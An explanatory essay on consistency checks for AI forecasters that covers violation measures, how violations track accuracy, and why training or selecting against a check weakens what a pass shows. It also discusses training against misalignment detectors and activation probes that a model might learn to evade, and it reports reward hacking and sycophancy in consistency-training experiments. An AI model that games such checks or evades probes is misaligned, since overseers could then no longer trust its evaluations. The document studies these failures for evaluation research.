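# Separating Training Relations from Evaluation Relations in Consistency Checks

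## What a consistency check is and what it shows about a model not trained on it

A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to related questions fit together. If a forecasting system gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and anyone can tell before the vote. Such checks don't require knowing the correct answers, so researchers propose them for questions where nobody has those answers, such as forecasts about the 2030s, chess positions that an engine evaluates better than any grandmaster, and bail decisions whose correctness people dispute.

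Consistency checks need no answer key, which also makes them convenient for training. A developer can generate thousands of related questions, measure how inconsistent the model's answers are, and train the model to reduce the inconsistency. After that, passing a check may reflect little more than the training. To guard against this, machine learning developers usually keep some test material out of training, which for consistency checks means training on some relations between questions and reserving others for evaluation. How much a reserved relation can add depends on what a check shows about a model that was never trained for consistency.

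### Relations between questions, conditions on answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) describe the general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester chooses inputs that are related in a way a person can verify. Logic or the rules of the domain then guarantee a second relation between the correct answers, even though nobody knows those answers. The tester then checks whether the model's answers satisfy this second relation. Software engineers call this idea metamorphic testing, in which they run a program on related inputs and compare the outputs.

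For forecasting, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, write a check as

R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ S(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ)).

The forecaster F is a function that gives each yes-or-no question a probability between 0 and 1. R is a relation between questions, and S is a condition on their probabilities. S must hold however the events turn out, and also for the probabilities of anyone who judged the chances correctly. The last part of the definition is a violation measure V, which is zero exactly when the answers meet S and larger when they violate it more.

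A rule of this form is a relation type, and one concrete set of questions to which it applies is a check instance. Four relation types will come up often:

- Negation: F(P) + F(not P) = 1.
- Paraphrase: if P and Q describe the same event, F(P) = F(Q).
- Consequence: if P implies Q, F(P) ≤ F(Q). A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least 50% to survive the group stage.
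- Conditional probability: F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q).

The scheme also applies to outputs other than probabilities. Fluri and colleagues mirrored chess positions so that White and Black swapped pieces, which should leave the evaluation unchanged. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with altered criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse.

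### Putting a number on a violation

The obvious measure for negation is how far the probabilities the model gives to a statement and its negation are from summing to one. Fluri and colleagues used this measure and devised a separate one for each of their other relation types, so violations of different types are hard to compare. Paleka and colleagues replaced these measures with the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model.

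They treat the model's probabilities as prices in a market. A trader may move the price of any question. If the event happens, the trader earns the logarithm of the new price minus the logarithm of the old one; if it does not happen, the same formula applies to one minus the price. The trader picks new prices that make the worst-case total profit as large as possible, and that guaranteed profit is the violation. For negation the problem has an exact solution:

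V = −2 log( √(F(P) × (1 − F(not P))) + √((1 − F(P)) × F(not P)) ).

If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, the two square roots are √0.20 ≈ 0.447 and √0.30 ≈ 0.548, their sum is 0.995, and V is about 0.01. The trader gains this amount by moving the event's probability to about 0.45 and the negation's to about 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the first question and gains 0.117 on the second. If it does not happen, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The net gain is about 0.01 in both cases.

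Paleka and colleagues chose this value, by convention, as the failure threshold for every relation type, so a check instance fails when V reaches 0.01. That corresponds to giving a Republican and a Democratic presidential victory probabilities that add up to 110%. The threshold leaves room for noise, since answers of 0.5 and 0.51 produce a violation of only 0.0001. The logarithms also make the measure stricter near certainty. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 miss a sum of one by 0.10, as do answers of 0.89 and 0.01, but the second pair's violation is about 0.057, more than five times as large. Besides this arbitrage measure, they use a frequentist one, which counts how many standard deviations the answers lie from those of a forecaster that estimates each probability from a limited number of simulated worlds.

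Language models often fail by these standards. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation instances that Paleka and colleagues built from prediction-market questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) measured a newer system, a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search, before they trained anything for consistency. Its squared miss on negation pairs still averaged 0.047, or a typical miss of about 0.2.

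Such figures depend on both the model and how it is asked. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, on 480 negation pairs and obtained its probabilities in two ways. When they used the probability the model assigned to "yes" as its next word, the sum for each pair differed from one by 0.293 on average, mostly because the sums were too low. When they had the model write out its probability, the average difference was 0.122 and the sums tended to be slightly too high. A comparison of violations before and after training therefore has to use the same method both times, or it will mix the effect of training with the effect of the method.

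### A failure proves an error, a pass proves very little

If every answer in a check instance is correct, S holds, so when S fails, at least one answer must be wrong. We can conclude this without knowing the correct answers, but the failure alone doesn't show which answers are wrong. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40 and the chance of winning by at least 5% at 0.50. Winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, so it can't be more likely. The true chances could be 0.50 and 0.40, in which case both answers are wrong, or 0.40 and 0.30, in which case only the second is wrong.

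An inconsistent forecaster could have done better on the group of questions as a whole without learning anything new about the world. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates and slightly extends a known theorem that replacing inconsistent probabilities with the nearest consistent ones lowers the total squared error however the events turn out. In the election example, the nearest consistent pair is 0.45 and 0.45. If the true chances are 0.40 and 0.30, the replacement makes the first answer, which was correct, worse but improves the second by more, and the pair's squared distance from the truth drops from 0.040 to 0.025.

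A violation proves nothing if the check instance is faulty, for example if a supposed paraphrase describes a slightly different event. This is a risk in large collections, where language models write most of the questions. Yuan and colleagues had a second model vet the generated questions, then read 50 approved groups of each relation type by hand. They found no faulty groups, but the error rate for each type could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Random variation between runs is a smaller concern. Fluri and colleagues asked identical questions repeatedly and attributed less than 20% of the large paraphrase violations to chance.

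A model can be useful despite a proven error. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, plays far better than any human, yet Fluri and colleagues found positions where rotating or mirroring the board, which should change nothing, shifted its estimated winning chance by as much as 69%. Mirroring changed the evaluation by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.4% of 400,000 positions. The frequency and size of violations matter more than their existence when judging a whole model.

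Passing a consistency check does not show that a model's answers are accurate. A model that assigns 0.9 to a statement and 0.1 to its negation passes because the two sum to one, even if the true chances are 0.2 and 0.8. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes the extreme case, a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's probabilities are perfectly coherent because they all come from one imagined world, so they will pass every check whose questions concern that world, even though all of them can be wrong.

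A forecaster that answers 50% to everything also passes many checks. Paleka and colleagues note that it satisfies negation, paraphrase and a relation they call expected evidence. Working through the formulas for all ten of their relation types shows that it satisfies seven in total. Conditional probability is one of the three it violates, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

Passing one relation type is also weak evidence that a model will pass the others. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Its error on negation was only 0.064. But when they asked it separately about three labels, exactly one of which applies, its three probabilities summed to more than one on 159 of 160 items, and the average sum was 1.14.

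Passing a check can still be evidence that a model is sound, meaning that it has the property the check is supposed to indicate, such as accuracy. The strength of this evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which sound models pass divided by the rate at which unsound models pass. Nobody has measured this ratio directly for forecasters. The closest substitute is the correlation between violations and accuracy across models.

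### How well violations track accuracy

Accuracy here means the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Paleka and colleagues compared up to fifteen forecasters built from eight language models, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Some forecasters wrote out their reasoning before answering and others did not. The questions concerned events after the models' training data ended, with 242 taken from the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold and a separate set of 1,000 generated from news articles. The researchers left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25 because including them would have made the result look stronger. The table gives the condition for each relation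 type and the correlation between its arbitrage violations and the Brier score. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Relation type | Condition on the answers | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), for equivalent P and Q | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), where P implies Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
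| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional probability | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
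| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Relation types differ in how closely they track accuracy. Conditional probability and its chained version track it closely on both sets of questions. Negation, the check most people think of first, does so on only one.

The −0.36 correlation does not show that consistent answers to negated questions go with bad forecasting. With at most fifteen forecasters, a correlation must reach roughly 0.5 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and several of these forecasters share an underlying model, which weakens the evidence further. Correlations also depend on how violations are measured. For expected evidence on the platform questions, the correlation is 0.20 with the arbitrage measure and 0.77 with the frequentist one.

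On the news questions, the three relation types with the highest correlations are the chained conditional, conditional probability and "but". These are also the only three that a constant answer of 50% violates. It would make sense for a check to be more informative when a forecaster cannot pass it by hedging. However, the correlation for "but" drops to 0.20 on the platform questions, so the pattern is at most suggestive.

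Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested a limited selection of forecasters and that the trend may not hold for future ones. They add that general capability could explain part of the trend, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, they correlated the Brier score with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge that does not measure consistency. The correlation was 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The arbitrage measure for all ten relation types together reached 0.62 and 0.49, a modest improvement. Conditional probability alone does much better than MMLU, but anyone who picks it as the best of ten relation types after seeing the results should expect a smaller lead on new data.

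Andrews and Sarkar report a stronger link. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events about a stock's next-day return, for 100 combinations of stock and date in late 2025. They then computed the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting on all 14 events at once. The models' rankings by this profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91.

Two features of the study call for caution about the correlation between accuracy and coherence. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and the researchers could distinguish two models on accuracy in just 32 of 105 pairwise comparisons, compared with 101 on coherence. Several models also had training data from after the dates in question. A model that has memorized the outcomes will be both accurate and coherent as a result, so memorization alone could raise the correlation.

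In chess, the link between consistency and playing strength looks weaker. Fluri and colleagues found that Leela's violations became rarer when it searched more deeply, but that among engines of different designs, stronger ones were not necessarily more consistent.

### How a check becomes an optimization target

All these correlations come from models that nobody had deliberately made consistent on the relations being checked. A developer can make a model consistent on those relations in several ways, some of which don't change its weights.

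Training is the most direct way to reduce violations. The developer adds the violation to the training loss or rewards the model for low violations. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to revise the GPT-5.1 forecasts. About a third of the training objective penalized violations of three relation types: negation, its extension to several exclusive outcomes, and consequence. Dragonevskiy trained models against an adversary that searches for profitable bets.

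Correction at run time changes a model's answers without changing the model. Paleka and colleagues built such a system using their arbitrage measure, and they caution that a model could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better. The simplest correction moves the answers to the nearest set that satisfies the conditions. When Yuan and colleagues tested it, it removed every violation, as it does by construction, and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. When they instead instructed a language model to reconcile the answers, it also removed every violation, but the Brier score got 4% worse.

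Of the ways to optimize a model on a consistency check, selection is the easiest to overlook. A developer who compares several models, prompts or checkpoints and keeps the one with the fewest violations has optimized on the check, even if the training objective never included violations. Yuan and colleagues, for example, saved a checkpoint every 20 training steps and kept the one with the best combined score on separate validation questions. Violations made up about a third of that score.

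A relation type used to train, correct or select a system is a training relation for that system, and only a type used for none of these purposes can be an evaluation relation. Yuan and colleagues report 82 to 90% fewer violations, but these reductions all concern training relations, because they tested new questions with the same three relation types. Their evidence that the forecasts themselves improved is a 9.3% improvement in Brier score on questions published after the training period.

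## How training on a check changes what a pass means

The forecaster that Yuan and colleagues trained violates its three training relations far less than it did before. Training can achieve this by making the answers more accurate, or by making wrong answers agree with one another. How much a pass still counts depends on how often training does each. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds that a model is sound after a result = likelihood ratio × odds before the result.

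Odds are a probability divided by the probability of the opposite, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio compares how often sound and unsound models get the result, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

### Using a check only to reject models

Matt MacDermott's 2025 post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, applies this arithmetic to tests of whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on training language models against tests of their behavior, summarizes the argument. The same numbers work for any pass-or-fail test. A developer has a list of training methods, and 10% of the models these methods produce are sound. Sound models pass the test 90% of the time and unsound models pass it 10% of the time, so a pass has a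 likelihood ratio of 9.

If the developer trains 1,000 models, 100 are sound, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 unsound models, 90 also pass. Half of the 180 passing models are therefore sound, so a pass raises the chance that a model is sound from 10% to 50%.

A developer who can't train 1,000 models might train one, discard it if it fails, and try another method from the list until a model passes. That model still has a 50% chance of being sound. Each attempt has a 9% chance of producing a sound model that passes, a 9% chance of producing an unsound model that passes, and an 82% chance of producing a model that fails. A failure only leads to another attempt with the same chances, so the length of the search doesn't change the 50% figure. On average, the developer has to train 5.6 models to get one that passes.

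This reasoning requires the attempts to be independent. Suppose instead that the methods all share the same strength or flaw, so there is a 10% chance that every model is sound and a 90% chance that none is. A pass on the first attempt still means a 50% chance that the model is sound. But a failure on the first attempt lowers the odds from 1:9 to 1:81, and a pass on the second only brings them back to 1:9, or 10%. If the first pass comes on the third attempt, the chance is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying methods until a model passes will end up with a sound model 10% of the time, the same as with no test. Methods that one laboratory develops from similar data probably fall between these two cases, so anyone who reports a pass should also report how many models failed first.

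### Training against the check

The developer could instead change the training loss to penalize the model for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that if an unsound model fails the test, a small change to its weights is enough to make it pass while remaining unsound. Training finds such changes because they lower the loss. A pass is then almost no evidence of soundness, and the chance that the model is sound goes back to about 10%.

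Training might also convert only some of the failing models. Let b be the share of unsound models that pass before training, and let g be the share of failing unsound models that training turns into passing unsound models. The unsound pass rate becomes

b + g(1 − b).

With MacDermott's numbers, and with sound models still passing 90% of the time, the results are:

| g | Unsound models that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Sound models among those that pass |
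|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.9 | 9% |

Most of the loss comes early. At g = 0.5, the number of unsound models that pass has grown from 90 to 495, while the number of sound models that pass is still 90. The last figure is 9%, slightly below the 10% of all models that are sound, because 10 of the 100 sound models still fail. If training makes those 10 pass too, every model passes and the figure is exactly 10%.

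This can happen without a model deceiving anyone. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, when the true chances are 0.2 and 0.8. Training on negation might move the answers to 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to one, so the forecaster now passes. The theorem that Dragonevskiy restates guarantees that the new pair is closer to the truth, but the forecaster is still badly wrong, since its squared distance from the true chances only falls from 0.34 to 0.32.

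### Improving a model without being able to measure it

In the cases so far, training has only made unsound models look sound. It can also fix them, for example when a forecaster becomes more consistent because it has learned to reason about base rates.

Suppose training repairs 30% of the failing unsound models and disguises the rest, so that every model passes afterwards. Out of 1,000 models, 810 were unsound and failing. Training makes 243 of these sound and leaves 567 unsound but passing. With the 100 models that were sound from the start, the developer now has 343 sound models, or about 34%. The developer's models are more than three times as likely to be sound as before.

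The check can't detect this improvement. Both sound and unsound models now always pass, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. The developer would see 1,000 passes however many of the 810 models training had repaired, even though the share of sound models could be anywhere from 10%, if it had repaired none, to 91%, if it had repaired all of them.

A second check that was not used in training can distinguish these cases. If 90% of sound models and 10% of unsound models pass it, as with the original test, a pass multiplies the odds of soundness by 9 and raises its probability from 34% to about 82%. The overall pass rate also indicates what share of the failing unsound models training repaired. It would be 18% if training had repaired none of them, 37% if it had repaired 30%, and 83% if it had repaired all. A developer who trains only one large model gets a single result instead of a rate, and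 would have to estimate the repaired share from smaller experimental models.

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in people who adapt to a decision rule. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call a response improvement if it changes the quality that the rule is meant to predict, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. Their example is a company that favors job applicants who contribute to open-source software. If such work makes people better engineers, applicants who do more of it improve. If good engineers merely happen to enjoy open-source work, an applicant can do more of it without becoming any better at the job. They define the improvement that a rule f encourages as

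I(f) = E[Y after people adapt to f] − E[Y],

where Y is true quality. By this definition, the training run that repaired 30% of the failing models produced improvement, since the share of sound models rose by 24 percentage points, even though it disguised more than twice as many models as it repaired. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) allows for such mixtures by letting manipulation and real improvement occur in the same model, with the extent of manipulation depending on the rule in use.

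Consistency is like open-source work in the less fortunate version of the example, since accurate answers are consistent but answers can be consistent without being accurate. Miller and colleagues show that a rule based entirely on a symptom of quality can still lead people to improve, provided that changing the symptom together with its cause is easier than changing the symptom alone. For training, this suggests that a model becomes more accurate when better reasoning is the easiest way to become consistent, and only learns to pass the check when something else is easier. They also prove that designing a rule that reliably encourages improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. A developer therefore can't expect to tell from violation counts alone whether a model became more accurate or only learned to pass.

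### Repair and disguise in actual training runs

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) report a single training run that first improved a model and then ruined it. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, write 32 solutions to each problem, treated the most common final answer as correct, and rewarded every solution that reached it. The training relation was thus agreement between repeated answers to the same question, which is like a paraphrase check except that the question isn't reworded.

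At first, this worked well. On three sets of competition problems that the model had not trained on, peak accuracy was about double the original model's. With two of the three training datasets, the peak roughly matched the result of training on the correct answers. With the third and hardest, a collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed as the reward for agreement jumped. The model's outputs had become nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

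Anyone who judged these models by agreement alone would have preferred the collapsed one. The researchers could see the collapse because they had correct answers, and holding out 1% of DAPO with its answers was enough for them to stop training near the peak. Nobody can do this for questions without known answers, but a relation not used in training might catch the same failure. A model that gives one answer to everything would fail a check that asks for a quantity and then for twice that quantity.

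The run also fits the idea that training produces whichever behavior is easier to learn. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy kept improving for much longer. They suggest that on hard problems, abandoning prior knowledge is easier for a model than learning the mathematics. Fixing the majority answers in advance with the original model also made training more stable.

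*From the Inside Out* (2026) directly compares two rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. One rewarded agreement with the majority answer, and the other rewarded correct answers. The share of solutions that gave the majority answer rose much faster under the agreement reward, but accuracy did not improve to match. High agreement was therefore weaker evidence of accuracy in the model rewarded for agreement.

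Rewards for self-consistency drive a model toward whichever answer it initially gives most often, according to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026). Suppose a model solves one problem correctly in 60% of its attempts, and on another gives the correct answer in 40% and the same wrong answer in 60%. Training for agreement can bring it to 100% correct on the first problem and 0% on the second. Agreement with the majority then rises from 60% to 100% on both, while average accuracy stays at 50%. Developers can add a bonus that keeps the model trying different answers, but the paper proves that a bonus that treats all answers alike preserves their order from most to least frequent. Such a bonus can keep the correct answer from disappearing, but can't move it ahead of a wrong answer that started out more common.

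Consistency training can reduce one flaw and worsen another. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open-weight models a known flaw, trained them for consistency in seven different ways, and measured the flaw again, which let them assess soundness separately from consistency. One method pairs prompts with and without wording that tends to trigger the flaw, and trains the model's internal activations on the first to match those on the second. It reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how its work is scored, by an average of 55.2 percentage points, but increased sycophancy, here the habit of confirming a user's wrong answer, by 18.8 points.

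They attribute the difference to how stable each flaw was. Reward hacking took many different forms, so pressure to behave consistently tended to weaken it. The sycophantic models were often sycophantic even on prompts without the triggering wording, so training taught them to copy the flaw. Instruction tuning also mattered. Across the consistency methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

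Part of the improvement may have had little to do with consistency. When Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on their own outputs, without comparing or selecting answers, reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs, by 7.1 points on average. On StrongREJECT, a test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. The flaws in these experiments were artificial, so the effect sizes may not carry over to commercial models. Still, the results support Africa and Mani's advice to run safety tests after consistency training as well as before it.

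### Failures keep their value

Training on a consistency check makes a pass weaker evidence that a model is sound, because more unsound models then pass. Any violation that remains after training still proves an error, provided that the check instance is valid.

The same holds for judging a whole model. In MacDermott's example, 10% of sound models and 90% of unsound models fail before training, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 and lowers the chance of soundness from 10% to 1.2%. Suppose training makes the same share of failing models pass in both groups, say 90%, without repairing any. Out of 1,000 models, 1 sound and 81 unsound models still fail, a tenth as many as before. The likelihood ratio for a failure is still 1/9, and 1.2% of the failing models are still sound, but the ratio for a pass has dropped from 9 to about 1.1.

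This depends on training affecting both groups equally. In the earlier table, training changed only unsound models, so at g = 1 the only models that still fail are 10 sound ones, and a failure would show that a model is sound. Real training is unlikely to be so selective, but faulty check instances can cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose that 2% of the supposed paraphrases in a collection describe different events, and that an accurate model gives them different probabilities. If the model fails 40% of instances before training, at most one failure in twenty comes from a faulty instance. If it fails only 4% afterwards, up to half of the failures could, so it becomes more important for someone to read the failures as they become rarer.

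### Training on a check or holding it back

MacDermott concludes that it may be much better to use a test for rejecting models than for training them. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, dil leik og, replied that this is too simple, because both uses change which models the developer ends up with, and the models that training would have produced without the test are not special. In the commenter's view, training on the test makes a pass less informative, but it may also produce more models that are sound to begin with. The commenter added that developers can do only so many training runs, and that fewer models often pass a stricter procedure.

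Bayes' rule supports the first part of this objection. The final odds are the likelihood ratio times the odds before the test, so training on a check helps if it raises the initial odds by a larger factor than it lowers the ratio. In the example, training until every model passes lowers the ratio from 9 to 1. To match the 50% chance of a sound model that the developer could get by rejecting failures, training must raise the initial odds ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. That requires repairing about 49% of the unsound models that fail. If training repairs 30% of them, the chance is 34%, and the developer should have held the check back. If it repairs 60%, the chance is 59%, and training was the better choice. Every model passes in both cases, so the developer needs another measure to find out which choice was right.

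A developer with two checks can train on one and hold back the other. The next table assumes that both checks have the original pass rates, that their errors are independent, and that training repairs 30% of the unsound models that fail a check it uses.

| Use of the two checks | Sound models among those accepted | Models trained per acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Reject on both | 90% | 11.1 |
| Train on one, reject on the other | 82% | 2.7 |
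| Train on both | 37% | 1 |

The limit on training runs now matters. A developer who is limited to three runs and uses both checks to reject models has only a 25% chance of getting an acceptable model. Training on one check raises this to 76%, but it also raises the chance of accepting an unsound model from about 2% to 13%. Whether to train on a check depends on how much worse it is to release an unsound model than to release none.

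A developer who trains on both checks gets a model right away but has no way left to judge it. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for self-consistency, acknowledges a version of this limitation, noting that consistent behavior doesn't by itself guarantee honesty and that a model could become consistent by following a coherent but unsafe policy. It still expects consistent models to be easier to oversee. That would be a reason to train for consistency, but not to treat the resulting consistency as evidence of honesty.

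MacDermott also acknowledges that holding a test back may achieve little. If only 1% of models are sound and sound models are just twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of soundness to only 2%. A model would have to pass seven independent checks of this strength to raise that chance above 50%. The argument for training on the check is then stronger, because there is less to lose. If 90% of sound and 45% of unsound models pass, training need only repair about 2% of the failing unsound models to do as well as rejection. Either way, about 98% of the accepted models are unsound.

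A developer with several relation types might therefore hold back for evaluation the ones that best separate sound from unsound models, and train on the weaker ones. Based on the correlations Paleka and colleagues measured, conditional probability would be a better relation to hold back than negation, although correlations are not likelihood ratios.

### Grades of exposure

The examples so far treat a check as either trained on or untouched, but there are many cases in between. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* frames the question as how closely the evaluation measure's failures correlate with the training measure's. If both overlook the same unsound models, keeping one out of training helps little.

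The essay illustrates this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations to detect misbehavior. A developer might train a model against one fixed probe and then evaluate it with a new one, which the essay says should work fairly well. It cites the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who is more worried about rebuilding the probe every hundred steps or so during training, because the model could then learn to avoid every representation that such a probe can read. The final probe would be new in both cases, but its usefulness would depend on how training had changed the model.

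For consistency checks, exposure can take four forms:

- **None.** The developer has neither trained on the relation type or anything similar, nor used it to choose between models. A pass keeps its original likelihood ratio.
- **Selection.** The developer has kept a model because it passed. That pass counts in full, but only once. In MacDermott's example it brings the chance of soundness to 50%, and anyone who then cites the same pass as further evidence would wrongly arrive at 90%. Fresh instances of the same relation type add little if the model would pass nearly all of them for the same reason. Repeated selection on one reserved set also wears down its value.
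- **Training on similar relations.** The developer has held back the relation type itself, but training on another has taught some unsound models to pass it as well. This loss of diagnostic value is called spillover.
- **Direct training.** The developer has trained on the relation type, and the likelihood ratio of a pass moves toward 1.

The repair example shows how much spillover matters. After training on the first check, 34% of models are sound. If that training doesn't affect results on a second check, 82% of the models that pass the second check are sound. If the training also causes a quarter of the unsound models that would have failed the second check to pass it, the check's likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 2.8, and only 59% of the models that pass it are sound. If it causes half of them to pass, the ratio falls to 1.6 and the share to 46%.

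A developer who ignored the spillover would report 82% in all three cases. Negation and paraphrase are an obvious pair to worry about, because a model that always answers 50% passes both checks.

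## Deciding which relations count as separate

If a developer trains a model on negation and reserves paraphrase for evaluation, passing the paraphrase check may mean very little, because the same shortcut can satisfy both relations. How much a pass means depends on what else could have produced it.

### Degrees of separation

Suppose a developer trains a forecaster on negation, with pairs such as "Will the incumbent win the election?" and "Will the incumbent not win the election?", until it passes the consistency check nearly every time. The forecaster may have memorized the pairs, learned to subtract from one whenever "not" appears, or learned that the probabilities of opposites sum to one in any wording. Under each explanation, the forecaster would pass some new questions and fail others, so the developer can test the explanations by changing the evaluation questions. The table lists six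 changes, from smallest to largest.

| What changes | Example | What a pass rules out | What could still explain a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | A different election | Memorized answers | Habits tied to elections |
| Subject matter | A drug trial | Habits tied to one topic | A learned sentence template |
| Wording or format | "Will the incumbent fail to win?", or a request for odds | A learned template | The rule that opposites sum to one |
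| Relation type | The chances of three candidates, one of whom must win | The rule for opposites alone | A broader rule or a shortcut that satisfies both types |
| Family of relations | Conditional probability | The rules and shortcuts of the training family | Answers that fit together but are false |
| Kind of measurement | Brier score on questions that have since resolved | Coherence without accuracy | Skill that doesn't extend to unresolved questions |

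If a forecaster's answers all come from one imagined world, they satisfy every relation type, so consistency checks cannot expose the forecaster. The developer has to compare some answers with real outcomes, which in practice means asking about events that resolve soon.

Even new instances can reuse training questions. Paleka and colleagues built their relation types from shared sets of base questions. They paired each base question with its negation, and they combined related base questions for "and-or" and similar types. A developer who trained on their negation instances and reserved their "and-or" instances for evaluation would be testing a new relation type on many of the old questions. It is safer to divide the base questions first, then build the training and evaluation instances from separate shares.

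Wording can leak in a similar way. GPT-4o wrote the combined questions for all of these relation types, so a model trained on some types could learn GPT-4o's standard phrasing, which also appears in the reserved types. Having a person or another model write the evaluation questions would remove this overlap.

A developer can also change everything at once. This is better for deciding whether to trust a model, because a pass rules out the most explanations. But a failure doesn't show which change caused it, so changing one thing at a time is better for finding out what training taught the model. For example, if the forecaster passes on new elections but fails on drug trials with the same wording, what it learned evidently depends on the topic.

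### Relations that follow from other relations

A new name doesn't make a relation type new. The expected-evidence relation is

F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)).

In words, the probability of P today must equal the average of the two probabilities the forecaster would give after learning whether Q happened, weighted by how likely each result is. It follows from four simpler relations:

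1. Conditional probability, applied first to Q and then to not Q: F(P and Q) = F(Q) × F(P given Q), and F(P and not Q) = F(not Q) × F(P given not Q).
2. Negation: F(not Q) = 1 − F(Q).
3. Additivity: "P and Q" and "P and not Q" exclude each other, so the probability that one of them happens is F(P and Q) + F(P and not Q).
4. Paraphrase: "P and Q, or else P and not Q" describes the same event as P, so it must have the probability F(P).

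Therefore F(P) = F(P and Q) + F(P and not Q), and substituting the first two lines gives expected evidence. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an interest-rate rise at 0.4, and the chance of a recession at 0.5 if rates rise and 0.2 if they don't. Conditional probability and negation give 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for a rise with a recession and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for a recession without a rise. A forecaster that satisfies the four relations on these questions must put the overall chance of a recession at 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32.

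The "but" relation in Paleka and colleagues' list requires F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P). If P and Q exclude each other, "Q and not P" is just Q, so the relation implies additivity. Similar derivations show that negation, "but" and conditional probability together imply the remaining seven types.

| Relation type | Relation types that imply it | Constant answer of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Taken as given | Passes |
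| But | Taken as given | Fails |
| Conditional probability | Taken as given | Fails |
| Paraphrase | Negation, if the pairs mix wordings | Passes |
| Consequence | But, paraphrase | Passes |
| And-or | But, paraphrase | Passes |
| And | But, paraphrase | Passes |
| Or | But, paraphrase | Passes |
| Chained conditional | Conditional probability, applied twice | Fails |
| Expected evidence | Conditional probability, negation, but, paraphrase | Passes |

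Even paraphrase consistency can follow from negation consistency. If the probabilities of two wordings of a question each sum to one with the probability of the same negation, the two wordings must have the same probability. But if each wording is paired only with its own negation, a model could satisfy negation consistency while giving 0.5 to one wording and 0.7 to the other.

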